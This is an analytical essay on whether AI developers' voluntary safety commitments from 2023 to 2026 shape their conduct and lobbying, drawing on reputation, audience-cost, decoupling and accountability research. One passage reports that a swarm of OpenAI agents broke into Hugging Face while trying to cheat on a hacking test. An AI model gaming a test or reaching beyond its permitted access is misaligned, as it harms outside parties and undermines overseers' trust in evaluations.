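# How public safety commitments by AI developers affect their later conduct and lobbying

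## What AI developers have promised, and how a promise could change them

A public safety commitment is an AI developer's statement to outsiders that it will or will not do something to limit the dangers of its systems, whether or not a law enforces it. The most important developers here are those that train the largest general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since 2023 they have promised to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, publish their rules for handling severe risks, hold back models they cannot make safe and, most recently, let outside inspectors work inside the company. Almost all of these promises are voluntary. It is an open question whether they change what the companies later do in their laboratories or in their dealings with legislators, and some quite possibly make matters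 worse.

### The promises, from 2023 to 2026

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight points. The companies agreed to:

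1. attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), using both staff and outside experts;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model;
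7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias;
8. build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The commitments that concerned particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies intended all the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The law firm Jones Day called the commitments non-binding in *Leading Technology Companies Agree To White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). Ee and O'Brien pointed out at the time, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, that the companies never specified how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore find a danger, report it and still release the model without breaking its commitments.

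Developers partly filled that gap with safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and describes it as the first policy of its kind. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later that year. In these frameworks, developers typically make if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the developer promises to have stated safeguards in place or delay the work.

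Governments soon asked other companies for the same thing. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with 16 signatories. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the big American developers, now including xAI, alongside Mistral AI of France, Zhipu.ai of China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and others. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set out the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. The strongest clause, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI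 Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits companies "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds.

The Seoul text includes no penalty for a company that does so anyway, and there was already some reason to worry that one would. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

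The pledges of 2026 followed a summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower progress in three steps. The first was "embedded evaluators", outside inspectors with lasting, employee-like access who would verify that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, and would report incidents. The second was agreement among companies in democratic countries on standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and the third was agreement between governments worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that his company would also adopt independent evaluators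 with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

On 29 September, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes a one-page document in which each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, give an internal team the authority to check that monitoring, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of all of this. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets no testing method and creates no common auditor, so the companies may choose their own. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino,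 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Business Standard adds that it is not a new law.

### What makes a promise testable

Only some of these promises are specific enough that a company could clearly break them. The Seoul deadline is easy to check, because a company either had or had not published a framework by the French summit. Under the seventh White House commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to think of a staffing decision that would plainly violate that. The Seoul clause on not developing a model at all falls between the two. It is exact about what a company must do if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input, and judges for itself whether the risk is acceptable.

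A promise may also depend on what rivals do. The limits on the pace of progress proposed by Anthropic's chief executive do, unlike the company's pledge to admit evaluators. Some of those limits would also need government help, because companies cannot lawfully agree to them on their own. A conditional promise can be made in good faith. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks developers' safety practices, recommends such promises when a step would hurt a company that took it alone and achieve little, provided the company explains what assurance it would need from the others. Without that explanation, the company can always avoid acting by saying that its rivals have done too little.

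Companies can change some promises more easily than others. The 2023 White House commitments contain no procedure for revision and were meant to stand until regulation replaced them. The signatories at Seoul reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", on condition that they publish the changes and their reasons. Karnofsky (2024) defends this looseness in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He compares if-then commitments to a minimum viable product, the rough first version that a software company releases to learn from its faults. He would rather have critics watch how often a company revises its framework, and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed, than complain about a lack of rigour. That seems right for a young science, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company relaxed a rule because the rule proved pointless or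 because a launch was due, since the published explanations can be very similar. Timing is a partial guide, because a change made a month before a model would have crossed a threshold deserves more suspicion than the same change made a year earlier.

Finally, promises differ in whether outsiders can check them. Under the third White House commitment, a company limits access to unreleased model weights to employees whose jobs require it, but no outsider has a right to verify this. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave companies an average score of 52%, based only on public disclosures.

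Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms, announced on 15 October 2026, of Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to those.

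Even this check requires the consent of the company being examined. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their reviewers, and Reuters had reported days earlier that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic and whose evaluation work Anthropic will fund directly.

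On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months, and may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. He also noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. If he is right, OpenAI judged its conduct by a looser promise made jointly with rivals instead of the stricter one Altman had made two weeks before the accord.

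### Four hypotheses

A promise could act on a developer in several ways, and each would leave different traces in its conduct and in its lobbying.

| Hypothesis | What it predicts for conduct | What it predicts for lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| **Caution**: the promise makes the developer more careful | New tests, staff and delays follow the promise; the developer keeps costly clauses and tightens weak ones | The developer accepts laws that require what it promised, and sometimes more |
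| **Entrenchment**: the promise makes the developer defend its position | Paperwork grows; risk assessments land conveniently below thresholds; known flaws in the rules survive | The developer presses for its own framework as the legal standard and resists other designs |
| **Substitution**: the promise takes the place of regulation | Effort rises while a law threatens and fades when the threat passes | The developer cites its promise as a reason to weaken or delay a law, or to have a national law override state ones |
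| **No effect**: the developer was careful already, or drops the promise when it costs too much | Conduct stays on its earlier course; clauses disappear when they begin to bind | Positions follow commercial interest and do not shift after the promise |

Public commitments could make developers more cautious, partly because a public deadline can make a company do work it would otherwise postpone. AI Lab Watch adds that announcing a good practice draws attention to it, earns the company credit and puts pressure on other companies to follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way this pressure reaches other companies. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this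 claim, and a company can take an interest in a practice without adopting it, but the mechanism is specific enough that researchers could look for evidence of it.

From the start, it was possible that voluntary commitments would take the place of regulation. Ee and O'Brien wrote in 2023 that the White House commitments might become "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine was hopeful in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), treating them as an interim accountability measure and a possible framework for later rules. At Seoul, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promises and said that regulatory measures would have to accompany them. The signatories of the 2026 accord conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's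 *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A developer can sign such a statement sincerely, or sign it and then oppose every bill that would give it effect, and only the lobbying record can distinguish the two cases.

The hypothesis that promises have no effect covers two kinds of company. The first was already cautious before it promised anything. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published safety frameworks before they went to Seoul, so their promise there to publish one cannot have caused them to do it. This is a selection effect, in which careful developers promise more and their conduct is wrongly attributed to the promises. The second kind of company makes a promise sincerely but abandons it when keeping it would hurt the business. Anthropic removed its own commitment to pause in 2026, and Mowshowitz, in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the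 Frontier Essay*, judges that the company sometimes does the right thing at its own near-term expense and sometimes does not.

Several of these effects could occur together. The same promise could make a company's engineers more careful and its lobbyists more hostile to a competing rule, so evidence about conduct is not enough to show how a promise affects lobbying.

### How to recognise entrenchment

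A hostile reader can take almost any defence of a policy for stubbornness, so entrenchment needs signs that an outsider could in principle observe. There are four:

1. The developer spends its effort on justification. It answers critics at length and leaves unchanged the rule they criticised.
2. Risk assessments bend to avoid a trigger. Assessors narrow a test, redefine a threshold or read an ambiguous result as a pass when a fail would oblige the company to delay.
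3. A bad rule survives because changing it would look like breaking a promise. The rule may be too strict as easily as too lax.
4. The developer lobbies to make its own framework the legal standard.

None of them is conclusive alone, and the last is especially easy to misread. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed legal duties for developers of the most powerful models: a published safety framework, a risk report at least every six months, notice of serious security incidents within 15 days, and at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Much of that resembles what Anthropic already does. A company might propose such duties to write its own habits into law, or because it had found the practices useful and wanted its rivals held to them. The useful test is whether the developer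 also supports duties that would require it to change. The requirement that the evaluator have no financial ties looks like such a duty, since Accenture would struggle to meet it.

### The missing comparison

The effect of a promise is hard to measure because no one can observe how the same developer would have acted without it, and almost no similar developers have promised nothing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in 2023, the Seoul commitments in 2024 and the accord in 2026. The accord's other two signatories had each signed an earlier set, Nvidia the White House commitments in September 2023 and xAI the Seoul commitments. There are also so few companies that one unusual chief executive can move the average.

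The companies also chose whether to make promises, which could bias, in either direction, a comparison between those that did and those that didn't. If cautious developers sign more readily, promises will look more effective than they are. If developers sign when they fear a law or have just had an accident, signatories will look worse than other developers, and a useful promise may appear to do harm. A developer that promises to publish its test results can also seem more reckless than a rival that publishes nothing, simply because critics have more evidence about it.

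A promise's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of other events around the same time. OpenAI's evaluator agreements of November 2026 came after the Hugging Face break-in, Altman's pledge, the White House accord, an industry-wide investigation opened by the Federal Trade Commission (the American consumer-protection agency), and Anthropic's deal with METR a month before. Any of these might have been enough to prompt the agreements. OpenAI credited the accord, but a company's account of its own motives is weak evidence of what it would have done without the accord.

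Researchers can therefore make only partial comparisons. They can follow one developer before and after a promise, compare a specific clause with a vague one that the same developer signed on the same day, or examine cases where keeping a promise cost money. Laboratory experiments can assign commitments to people at random, and studies of older industries can compare firms that signed their sector's pledge with firms that never did. Both make it easier to isolate the effect of a commitment, but neither studies AI developers.

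## Theories of why a public promise binds, fails or backfires

A company that breaks a voluntary promise pays no fine, so if the promise restrains the company at all, something other than the law must deter a breach. The usual explanation is reputation. A developer deals with the same recruits, customers, officials and rivals year after year. If they remember what it promised and can see what it did, they will trust it less after a breach, and the developer has to weigh that loss against whatever it would gain by breaking the promise.

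### Reputation and the price of a breach

Suppose a developer loses D by keeping a promise, for instance in sales when it delays a model. If it breaks the promise, outsiders notice with probability p, and it then loses R in trust. The expected loss from a breach is pR, so a developer that cares about nothing else keeps the promise when pR is greater than D. With illustrative values of D = 2, R = 5 and p = 0.3, the expected loss from a breach is 1.5, which is less than 2, so the developer breaks the promise. If p rises to 0.6, the expected loss is 3 and the developer keeps the promise.

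A long record of kept promises may therefore be very weak evidence that a developer will keep the next one. With p at 0.6, the developer breaks its promise as soon as D passes 3, and D can change quickly. A month's delay does a developer little harm when rivals are far behind, but a great deal when one of them is about to release a better model. R can change too. It is a sum of losses spread over future years, so it deters a company less if the company may run out of money next year or its leaders believe that the next model will settle the race.

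So far the developer can only keep its word or openly break it. Under an if-then commitment, the developer usually judges for itself whether a model has reached the capability threshold, so it can also declare that the model falls short. Suppose that doing this against the evidence carries a loss of 1.4, since someone has to narrow the tests, explain away awkward results and persuade doubtful colleagues. Suppose also that outsiders, who rarely see the raw results, catch the distortion only one time in twenty and then impose the same penalty, R, as for an open breach. The developer's expected loss is then 1.4 + 0.05R.

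| R (illustrative) | Keep the promise | Break it openly (p = 0.3) | Declare the threshold not reached | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.65 | Break it openly |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 1.9 | Declare the threshold not reached |
| 15 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.15 | Keep the promise |

Doubling R from 5 to 10 would make the developer cautious if its only alternative were an open breach. Because it can also grade its own model, it distorts the assessment instead. This is arguably worse than an open breach, because outsiders then believe that the model is less capable than it is. Self-grading leads to distortion even in the reassuring case above, with R = 5 and p = 0.6, since 1.65 is less than 2. Honesty becomes the developer's best option only when R exceeds 12.

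Raising the chance of catching a distorted assessment works better. If inspectors who can read the test results catch it 15% of the time instead of 5%, the developer's expected loss from distorting it rises from 1.9 to 2.9 at R = 10, and the developer keeps the promise. This is a fairly strong argument for putting evaluators inside companies and a weaker one for louder criticism from outside.

This can happen without anyone in the company lying. An assessor who knows that one reading of an ambiguous result will cost the company a quarter's revenue may find the other reading more convincing. People who have already taken a position also tend to focus on justifying it, which psychologists call defensive bolstering. Karnofsky, who defended if-then commitments in 2024, has since reported this general kind of pressure on risk assessment at Anthropic.

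### Audience costs

In the reputation model, R is the same on every day after the promise. The political scientist James Fearon modelled a situation in which the penalty for retreat grows. His 1994 paper, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, treats an international crisis as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side hopes to outlast the other. At every moment, each leader chooses to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, a penalty imposed by onlookers that increases for as long as the public confrontation lasts. Surprisingly, once a crisis has begun in the model, the publicly visible balance of military strength and interests has no direct effect on who backs down. The side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down.

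Snyder and Borghard (2011) explain in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that public threats work in two ways in this theory. They show resolve, because a leader who did not mean to fight would hesitate to risk the penalty for backing down. They can also commit a leader to fighting, even one who lacked sufficient reason to fight before making the threat.

An AI developer's audience would be the employees who joined because of its safety record, the customers who chose it for the same reason, and the officials it has told about its policy. Each time the company cites the promise in a speech or hearing, backing out should become more damaging. A developer with such an audience should keep its promise longer under commercial pressure than one whose staff and customers never cared about safety.

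The penalty that makes a company keep a good rule can also lock it into a bad one, so entrenchment needs no separate cause. In Fearon's account, leaders can end up at war over stakes that did not justify one. A developer in the same position may keep running a useless test.

Snyder and Borghard doubt that the penalty is usually large. They searched the histories of crises since 1945 for these audience costs and found hardly any. Leaders mostly avoided threats they could not back out of. Publics cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched an earlier statement, and Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Citizens cared about national honour whether or not anyone had issued a threat. The authoritarian governments that received threats did not understand audience costs in the way the theory requires.

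They also list excuses that a leader can use to escape a threat. The leader can argue that the opponent's action was not the kind the threat covered, that a token gesture has already carried out the threat, or that the real response will come later. A developer facing an inconvenient threshold could similarly argue that the model has not truly crossed it, that a light safeguard satisfies the policy, or that the full safeguards will follow after the launch. The first of these excuses is the distorted assessment from the reputation model.

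The historical record cannot settle whether audiences punish leaders for empty threats. As Snyder and Borghard acknowledge, if leaders avoid bluffing because they fear punishment, historians will rarely see anyone punished. Their point that audiences care more about the substance of a policy than about whether leaders keep their word seems the most relevant to AI. Customers who like a new model may well forgive the broken promise that came with it, in which case only people who already cared about safety would hold the developer to its word.

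### When the promise only sorts the companies

If Fearon is right that the consequences of breaking a promise deter insincere companies from making one, the companies that promise will be those that expected to behave well anyway. Anyone who compares them with other companies will then overestimate the promise's effect.

In a hypothetical case, five cautious firms act safely 80% of the time, with or without a promise, and all five promise. Five other firms act safely 30% of the time and promise nothing. The firms that promised act safely 50 percentage points more often, but none of that gap is due to the promise. Outsiders still learn from the promises which firms are cautious, and a customer could sensibly use that to choose a supplier. But if a government persuaded the other five firms to sign the same text, they would still act safely only 30% of the time.

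The comparison is still misleading when a promise has some effect. If the cautious firms had acted safely 70% of the time before they promised and 80% afterwards, and nothing else changed, the gap between the groups would again be 50 points, but the promise would account for only 10 of them. The comparison can also understate a promise's effect. If the careless firms promise, perhaps after a scandal, and improve from 30% to 45%, while the cautious firms see no need to sign anything and stay at 80%, the firms that promised look 35 points worse, although the promise improved their conduct by 15 points.

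### Rhetorical entrapment

Audience costs require an audience with the power to punish. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig describes how earlier words can constrain parties that nobody can punish. In *The Community Trap* (2001), he asks why the European Union opened accession negotiations in 1998 with the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia, when most of its members had reasons to delay. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland stood to lose farm and regional funds, and France apparently feared a shift of influence towards Germany. When the Union had twelve members, only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted an early and firm commitment to enlargement. The applicants had little leverage, because the Union accounted for about 40 to 65% of most of these countries' trade, while trade with all of them averaged no more than 5% of its members' external trade.

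The applicants used the Union's own declarations against it. Governments had justified European integration from the start as a community of all the continent's liberal democracies, and the applicants and their supporters pointed out that keeping new democracies waiting was inconsistent with this. Schimmelfennig calls the tactic rhetorical action, the strategic use of arguments based on shared norms. It works on parties that accept a community's values in general but pursue their own interests in particular cases. Such a party must have endorsed the norm earlier, but whether it was sincere matters little, because when others expose the gap between its declarations and its conduct, a sincere party feels ashamed and an insincere one worries about its standing. The reluctant governments' interests did not change, but they stopped opposing enlargement openly because they could no longer do so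 without losing credibility.

A party under this pressure can resist by playing the norm down, reinterpreting it, denying that it applies to the case or appealing to a competing value. A developer that once promised to pause might say that it meant to pause only if rivals did too, or that staying at the frontier does more for safety than stopping would. According to Schimmelfennig, these responses are limited because a clear and internally consistent norm is hard to reinterpret, and a party that changes its arguments from one occasion to the next loses credibility. Critics should therefore find it easiest to hold a developer to promises that are exact and often repeated. The Seoul clause on halting development is less useful to them, because a developer that sets its own thresholds could probably release a risky model without contradicting anything it had signed.

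In this theory, entrapment silences opponents without persuading them. A developer that has called for regulation may be embarrassed to attack a bill in public but still dislike it as much as before. It would probably go quiet, object in private, or object to the details, and a researcher who read only its public statements would mistake this for support.

It is uncertain how well the theory applies to AI developers. European governments valued their membership of a community and had to face the same colleagues at the next summit. AI developers belong to no comparable community, although they recruit from a small pool of researchers who know one another. The theory is also under review for its original subject, enlargement. In *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024) debate with Schimmelfennig whether established theories still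 explain enlargement since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### Aspirational talk

In the European case, the pressure came from governments that wanted a different policy, but it can also come from a company's own employees. *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) examines corporate social responsibility (CSR), the duties to society that a business takes on voluntarily. It argues that a gap between a company's words and its actions can stimulate improvement, even if the company never fully lives up to its words. This disputes the common view that CSR talk is superficial compared with action. The premise is that talk is itself a form of action, because announcing an aim changes what people can ask for. For example, an engineer who wants another month of testing can quote the chief executive's speech to a manager who would otherwise refuse.

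Lisa Koep interviewed corporate social responsibility (CSR) professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States. One executive calls public statements a "commitment device" in Emerald Publishing's summary of her study, *Companies need to be ambitious with their CSR strategies. This is why*. This is suggestive at best, because people who help to run CSR programmes for a living have reason to believe that the statements matter.

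Aspirational talk can also backfire. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) describes managers who use lofty rhetoric to persuade themselves. Employees start to compare the rhetoric with practice. If the managers carry on, the tension grows until employees disengage, and the company loses the help of people who might have brought practice closer to the rhetoric. Avoiding this takes more "agonistic" rhetoric, which leaves room for open disagreement.

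If aspirational talk works in AI companies, their practices should come to match their statements over a few years, and employees should cite those statements along the way. AI Lab Watch recommends that developers explain their plans for various situations and keep those plans distinct from binding commitments. That would let a company announce an ambitious aim without breaking its word if it falls short. But critics would have less to hold the company to, so a plan that never becomes a commitment is also easier to forget.

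### Decoupling

The gap between words and practice may also be permanent. In the classic explanation, published in 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal policies and departments partly because the outside world expects them, and that adopting them brings legitimacy whether or not they help with the work. Since following them strictly may interfere with the work, the organisation keeps the formal structure, lets daily practice continue separately and avoids inspecting itself closely, which is called decoupling. A safety framework is a natural candidate for decoupling, since governments expect a developer to have one but following it burdens the people who have to ship the product.

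Firms can decouple policy from practice without intending to. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational corporations and found that firms facing identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged unplanned. At an AI developer, a policy team may in good faith write a rule that the people training the model never read.

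The kind of promise a developer breaks helps distinguish decoupling from the calculation in the reputation model. A developer that calculates will break promises that are burdensome to keep, while a decoupled one will also miss easy ones because keeping them isn't part of anyone's job. If a company fails to produce a report that would have taken a week to write, decoupling is the more likely explanation.

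Outside scrutiny should narrow the gap between policy and practice, and *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* reconsiders the theory for organisations facing growing pressure to align the two. But a company can do exactly what its policy requires and gain very little from it, for example by running every promised test on schedule when the tests do not measure the danger. Organisation scholars call this means-ends decoupling. An auditor who checked only whether the company had kept its promises would not detect it.

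### Forestalling regulation

A promise may also do harm by preventing a better rule, though Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) take a less cynical view in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. They treat politics as a market that consumers can enter if they pay the cost of organising. Firms restrain themselves voluntarily to deter consumers from organising, much as an established firm might try to keep a competitor out.

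Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and the campaign to win it would cost 4. If firms do nothing, the public campaigns and gains 6 on net. If firms voluntarily provide protection worth 7, the law would add only 3, which is less than the campaign would cost, so no one campaigns. In this version, forestalling regulation leaves everyone better off, because the firms avoid the stricter law and the public gets 7 instead of 6. The firms must still provide substantial protection, since anything worth less than 6 would not have stopped the campaign.

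That good result depends on the public knowing how much protection it is getting. Suppose the promised protection appears to be worth 7 but is really worth 2, because the companies have decoupled policy from practice. People still see no point in campaigning, so they end up with 2, whereas an informed public would have campaigned and ended up with 6. In this example a hollow promise is worse than none, because the public would have got the law if the firms had promised nothing. Such mistakes are plausible, given that *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking stricter rules.

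A company can also withdraw a promise quickly once the threat of legislation has passed, whereas a law usually lasts until someone repeals it. The public could campaign again, but that would mean repeating the effort of organising, and for the most severe risks it might be too late.

### Whether profit pressure overwhelms the promise

Some sceptics of self-regulation think all the theories of binding promises underrate the influence of money. They argue that staying at the frontier takes enormous computing power, which only technology giants and large investors can pay for. Those backers have little reason to fund a company that might withhold a model on altruistic grounds when a less scrupulous developer would take the money. On this view, a developer that wants to stay in the race must behave like a profit-maximiser even if its founders are sincere. The sceptics point to November 2023,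 when the formal powers of OpenAI's board turned out to count for very little. The board dismissed Altman, and within hours Microsoft came close to taking over most of the company's staff and computing.

The sceptics consider a safety framework weaker still, because it is an internal policy that a company's leaders can drop whenever they want. They do not expect public pressure to prevent this. In 2024 they pointed to Meta, which had published no safety framework and had suffered no visible political or commercial harm as a result. They also doubt that writing the frameworks into law would help much, since legislators would start from an outline that the companies had drafted to suit themselves. Meanwhile, they argue, the frameworks reassure officials and weaken the demand for independent legislation. They conclude that people worried about AI should pay much less attention to such policies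 and treat the companies' policy work as ordinary corporate lobbying.

In the reputation model, they are claiming that D rises without limit as the stakes grow, while R stays small. This forecast has held up reasonably well in at least one prominent case, since in 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. The Meta example is weaker than it looks. Meta had promised to publish a framework when it signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, which suggests that being without one was at least a little uncomfortable.

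The best reply is that these promises can affect conduct without being ironclad. A promise that breaks when D reaches 10 can still hold when D is 1 or 2, and much daily safety work consists of decisions where D is low, such as whether to run one more test or hire a second security engineer. In those cases, the prospect of an embarrassing headline may be enough. AI Lab Watch also expects that a developer becomes more likely to follow a good practice after announcing it, but does not claim that the announcement forces it to.

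A promise can also coordinate people inside the company. A published threshold tells the security team what it has to finish and by when, and it settles in advance an argument that would otherwise break out in the week of a launch. This can lower D itself. Suppose that waiting for safeguards would cost the developer 4 if it started building them only when the model was ready, and 2 if it had started a year earlier because its policy required them. With R = 5 and p = 0.6, a breach costs 3. The developer that started early keeps its promise, and the one that started late breaks it, although both face the same critics. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

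Anyone who makes this reply must admit that the promise will probably fail when keeping it requires the greatest sacrifice. A promise that governs only everyday decisions, where care takes little sacrifice, is still worth having if most of the risk comes from carelessness in those decisions. But if most of the risk comes from a few decisions to release or keep training a very capable model while a rival is close behind, the promise will fail just when the public is relying on it. The sceptics' worry about legislation is then the more serious one, because legislators might see a developer keep its promise in everyday decisions and conclude that they don't need a law covering the few dangerous ones.

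## Laboratory experiments on commitment and accountability

A person who has taken a position in public may examine it more carefully or may work harder to defend it. Psychologists have studied both reactions for decades. Their experiments avoid selection effects by assigning commitments at random, but almost all involve one person at a time, in a single session, with very little at stake.

### Thinking first and committing first

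The experiment closest to the situation of a developer with a published promise is reported in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989). The researchers asked 325 people for their views on four disputed policies: affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a nuclear weapons freeze and the death penalty. Some participants expected their answers to stay anonymous. The others were accountable, meaning that they expected to have to justify their views to another participant in a taped conversation. Some accountable participants knew nothing about their partner's politics, some expected a consistent liberal and some expected a consistent conservative.

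The researchers also varied the order of the tasks. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before marking their position on a set of scales. The other half marked their position first, so they had already committed themselves when they wrote down their thoughts. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the eight resulting groups.

Trained coders scored the written thoughts for "integrative complexity" on a scale from 1 to 7. A participant who thought capital punishment was barbaric and could not understand why anyone disagreed scored 1. Someone who found some crimes vile enough to deserve death, but also worried about executing the innocent, scored 3 for seeing two sides without connecting them. A score of 5 required some way of weighing the two sides, such as supporting execution only where guilt was certain and the crime especially vicious.

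| Expected partner | Complexity, thought first | Complexity, committed first | Attitude, thought first | Attitude, committed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

(Higher attitude scores, also out of 7, are more liberal.)

Among the participants who thought first, those who did not know their partner's views reasoned in the most complex way. They seem to have looked for flaws in their own opinions before the partner could, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism. Those who knew whether their partner was liberal or conservative shifted their own views in that direction.

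Among participants who had already recorded a position, accountability led to defensive bolstering and simpler reasoning. These participants also hardly adjusted their attitudes to suit the person they expected to meet.

Commitment had much less effect when participants were anonymous. Those who took a position before listing their thoughts reasoned about as complexly as those who listed their thoughts first. The sample leaned liberal, and participants who committed first listed more liberal thoughts (2.26 per issue against 1.75), so private commitment probably had some effect. But thinking became simpler only when people had taken a position and expected to defend it, which is roughly the situation of a developer that has published a promise.

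The participants who committed first knew beforehand that they would have to justify their positions, but they still bolstered them. Advance notice did not help when they had no time to think before taking a position. This is a problem for Karnofsky's argument that developers should publish rough safety frameworks and improve them later, because a company that has published a framework has a position to defend. Publishing early may still be right, but a company that does so should expect to find criticism of its rules less persuasive than it would have found the same criticism of a draft.

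These effects were large by the standards of psychology. By a calculation from the reported test statistics, accountability to a partner of unknown views raised complexity by roughly 0.9 standard deviations among people who thought first and lowered it by roughly 0.8 among people who had committed. In absolute terms, the effects were modest. Even the most self-critical group averaged only 2.05, below the score for recognising two sides of a question. The drop among committed participants who expected a conservative was just 0.17, and it was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which ignores possible change in the other direction. Tetlock and colleagues call the overall pattern robust and replicable, but they repeated the test only across four issues put to the same people in the same sitting.

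### Which audiences improve judgment

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces biases in judgment, has no effect on them or makes them worse. Accountability helps under fairly narrow conditions. People think most self-critically when they learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, do not know what the audience thinks, and expect questions about how they reached a judgment rather than how it turned out. It also helps if they regard the audience as well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask. Tetlock said in an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment at all. When people think an audience has no right to influence them, they may assert their views more vigorously or stop engaging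 with the task.

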